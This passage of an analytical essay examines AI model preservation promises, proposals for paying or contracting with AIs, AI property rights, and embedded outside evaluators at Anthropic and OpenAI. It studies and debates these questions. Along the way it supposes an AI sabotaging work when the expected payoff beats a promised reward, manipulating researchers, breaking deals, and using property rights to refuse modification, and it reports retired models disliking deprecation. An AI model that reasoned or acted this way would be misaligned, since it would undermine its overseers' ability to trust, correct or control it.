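   until Anthropic ceases to exist
   beneficiary:   the model
   accepted by:   nobody
   on failure:    no remedy
```

The last two lines make this a one-sided promise rather than a contract. The model doesn't agree to anything or owe anything in return, and it couldn't sue if Anthropic deleted the weights. Anthropic could presumably withdraw the promise by publishing a new page. It would also no longer be bound to keep anything if it went bankrupt, which is when a model would most need the promise.

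Anthropic has since gone further for one model. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, to developers. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also describes a newsletter in which the model was to publish weekly essays for at least three months. Anthropic's staff review the essays and can veto them but don't edit them. The company made no such commitment for other models. In *Model deprecations*, a page for developers, it promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. Requests to the model fail after that retirement. Anthropic also says there that it hopes to make old models public again "at some point".

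It is hard to know whether any of this gives a model what it wants. Opus 3 said it would like to share its "musings", but Anthropic suggested the newsletter. The company acknowledges that an interview's context and the model's trust in Anthropic can bias the answers. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, argues on behalf of the research group Anima Labs that many older Claude models strongly dislike being retired. Newer models object much less. Starlight suspects they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic, though the company may instead be treating them better. Anthropic also tries to train models to view retirement more positively, so a calm answer in an interview could be a result of that training.

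### Paying people who promise to pay the AI

A company that wants honest work from an AI it doesn't fully trust might offer a reward. But the AI has little reason to believe an offer that no court would enforce. Nardo (2025) describes a way around this in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*. The idea came out of a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil.

The AI names several people it trusts, and the company signs an ordinary contract with each of them. They publicly recommend that AIs work for the company, and the company pays them later if the AI was safe and useful for a fixed period, such as 2026 to 2028, and would spend the money acceptably. Each person separately promises the AI that they will spend the money as it asks. That promise isn't legally binding, but the contract with the company is, because both parties to it are legal persons. If the company refuses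 to pay, the people the AI chose can sue.

The reward's expected value to the AI only has to exceed that of the alternative. Suppose the AI thinks sabotage has a 10% chance of getting it something it values at 100, so sabotage is worth 10 to it. The company offers a reward that the AI values at 20. If the AI thinks it has a 60% chance of receiving the reward, honest work is worth 12 and is the better choice. If it thinks the chance is 40%, honest work is worth only 8 and sabotage is the better choice.

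A commenter, Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, objected that a sufficiently advanced AI will always gain far more by breaking the deal. In the example, a reward of 20 is too small if the chance of successful sabotage rises to 50%. Nardo replied that the scheme is for AIs that can't yet take over, "Claude-5 or -6, not -100 or -1000". Claude has since reached version 5.2, so by that estimate the period when such deals make sense has already started and may be short.

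Mikhail Samin objected that the AI can't easily tell whether the contracts exist. A company that controls everything its AI reads can show it a forged contract and a forged email from a trusted person. Nardo called this a big problem without a clever solution. An AI that moves freely around the internet could check more for itself, since a convincing video call is harder to fake than an email. But another commenter noted that such an AI would also be harder to monitor.

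Other commenters worried that the intermediaries might keep the money, or that the company might quietly settle with them. One suggestion was to put the money in escrow at the start, which would protect the AI but make the offer more expensive for the company. Buck Shlegeris, who had co-written a similar proposal, preferred a foundation with trustees to represent the AI's interests. A foundation could also become known well enough to appear in the AI's training data, which might make it more believable than a contract the AI sees for the first time. Nardo had come to think that most of the credibility would come from particular people's record of keeping promises, not from the legal mechanism.

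Stephen Fowler opposed making deals with AIs at all. He argued that they give AIs a new way to manipulate people, since prominent researchers would feel obliged to a system that may be very good at persuasion, and individual researchers might start to negotiate on their own. One reply was that an AI that can claim a promised reward is less likely to try something drastic. Fowler's concern is a good reason to delay payment. Nardo would not give AIs control of large resources until the danger has passed, but would donate $100 to a malaria charity at Claude's request to show that people keep their word.

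### Rights to contract and own property

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) proposes a more direct solution, letting AIs make contracts and own property themselves. It argues that these rights could make cooperation worthwhile for both sides. Without them, an AI with its own goals and the company that runs it can end up in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. The company might attack by deleting the AI after it has done the work, and the AI might attack by sabotaging the work. The invented numbers below give the value of each outcome, first to the company and then to the AI.

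| | AI cooperates | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Company attacks | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI cooperates, the company gets 4 by attacking and 3 by cooperating. If the AI attacks, the company gets 1 by attacking and 0 by cooperating. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and get 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

Now suppose a court makes whoever attacks pay the other side 2. A company that attacks a cooperating AI gets 4 minus 2, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. If the AI attacks, a company that cooperated gets 2 in compensation, which is more than the 1 it would get by attacking back. Cooperation is now the better choice for both. The right to contract isn't much use without property, because an AI that owns nothing can't pay compensation or keep what it receives.

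Nardo doubts that such rights are desirable, or that courts would establish and test them in time. A commenter on the proposal added that an AI with property rights over itself could refuse to be modified, which would make a dangerous AI much harder to correct. A law could avoid this by letting AIs hold money without owning their weights, but the company could still change the AI into one that no longer wants what it was promised.

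It is also unclear who would be paid. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model run at once and one of them reports a serious security flaw. The reward could go to that copy, which may stop running an hour later, to all the copies, or to the stored weights. If each copy got a share, making more copies would increase the model's total. Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, pointed out that a deal lasting several years needs an AI with continuous identity and intentions, and Nardo agreed that current systems were nothing like that. The law already handles companies, which have several owners and outlive their employees, so it could probably invent a rule for copies. It would be harder to write a rule for an AI whose goals change with its next round of training.

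The table also assumes that the AI values the compensation it is offered. Compensation deters a person who wants money or fears losing it, but an AI may not care about money. The wishes Anthropic recorded from its retired models were for better interviews, help for users and a place to write. These cost little to grant, but they wouldn't necessarily outweigh whatever a badly trained model hoped to gain from sabotage.

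### What would a home for an agent require?

*On the homelessness of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 essay, goes further than Anthropic or Nardo, arguing that an agent shaped by months of use is an individual and that shutting it down destroys that individual. On this view, an agent needs three things from whoever runs it:

```
substrate     computing power that nobody can revoke
persistence   it keeps running as long as it wishes
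identity      proof that it is the same agent as yesterday
```

These terms would demand a lot of a host. If the bookkeeping firm closed, its host would have to keep running an agent that had no work and no one to pay the 50 euros a month. Storing a copy would cost far less, but the essay argues that a program on a disk is only a description of a program. This is hard to reconcile with its praise for the Irish monks who saved ancient texts by copying them, since a manuscript on a shelf is also only a description until someone reads it. The monks' example is a better argument for Anthropic's policy of keeping the weights than for a duty to keep every agent running.

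The essay also conflicts with the sample agreement's deletion clause, because the essay locates an agent's individuality in its memory and history, not in the base model. The bookkeeping agent's memory consists largely of clients' invoices and bank statements. The clients have a strong interest in having these records deleted after 30 days, while the agent's interest in keeping them is uncertain. Anthropic's promise avoids this conflict because it covers only the model's weights.

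The essay presents a survey of 440 agent projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, to show that agents disappear all the time. Only 12.5% of the projects at least six months old were still maintained. This is weak evidence about hosting because a GitHub project is source code, not a running agent, and a finished program may need no further changes. The code also usually stays online after its developers stop working on it, so anyone can still copy and run it. The survey doesn't support the essay's claim that 88% of projects die within six months of creation either, because a project maintained for two years and then abandoned also counts as inactive. The survey measures how quickly developers lose interest, which a host's promises would not change.

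### Inspectors inside the company

Anthropic's preservation promise includes no outside check, though one would be fairly simple. Preservation is easier to verify than deletion, because a company can show that it still has a file but nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Anthropic could publish a hash of a model's weights when it retires the model. Years later, an on-site inspector could check the stored file against that hash, then run the model briefly to confirm that the company still has working software for it.

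An outside inspector would need access to Anthropic to check its preservation promise. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could verify the company's "safety practices and commitments", among other things. The preservation promise could arguably count as one of those commitments. On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members use the company's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

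A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as the four assessors. Two have published their terms in some detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.

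| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove non-public information | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for non-public information |
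| Limits on publishing | No veto | Employees' statements need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about internal-only models |
| What the evaluator may disclose | Whether redactions affected its findings | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions | Which access OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected its conclusions |

Transluce can also take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves its staff and decides on any request for more access.

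The right to disclose restrictions has already been useful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore know they can't check much of the reasoning, and METR could still publish its main conclusions. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Irish business, replied that the company could not share the unredacted report because the missing details could help competitors. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify.

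Redaction would matter less for a simple check. An inspector can confirm that a hash matches without revealing anything about the weights. Redaction would also matter less for some hosting clauses. If an inspector found that the host's staff had opened the bookkeeping firm's ledger three times in March, the firm could use the finding even if the host had removed the employees' names and the details of its systems.

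Critics of OpenAI's programme mostly complain about access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list, and an employee who knows about a broken promise may not want to raise it with OpenAI involved. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask for more people to be approved, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,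 welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

The more basic weakness is that the company being inspected chose its inspectors and can end the arrangement. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) made this objection in September, before Anthropic announced its terms, and added that METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. A bank can't dismiss its regulator, which weakens Amodei's earlier comparison of the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

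Apollo Research, METR and Transluce look for ways models might deceive or harm people. None of their announced assessments at OpenAI covers what the company owes its models, which is what the essay on homelessness would want inspected. A foundation like the one Shlegeris proposed could fill that gap. If Anthropic gave such a foundation a contractual right to check the stored weights once a year, the foundation, as a legal person, could demand the inspection and sue if Anthropic refused.
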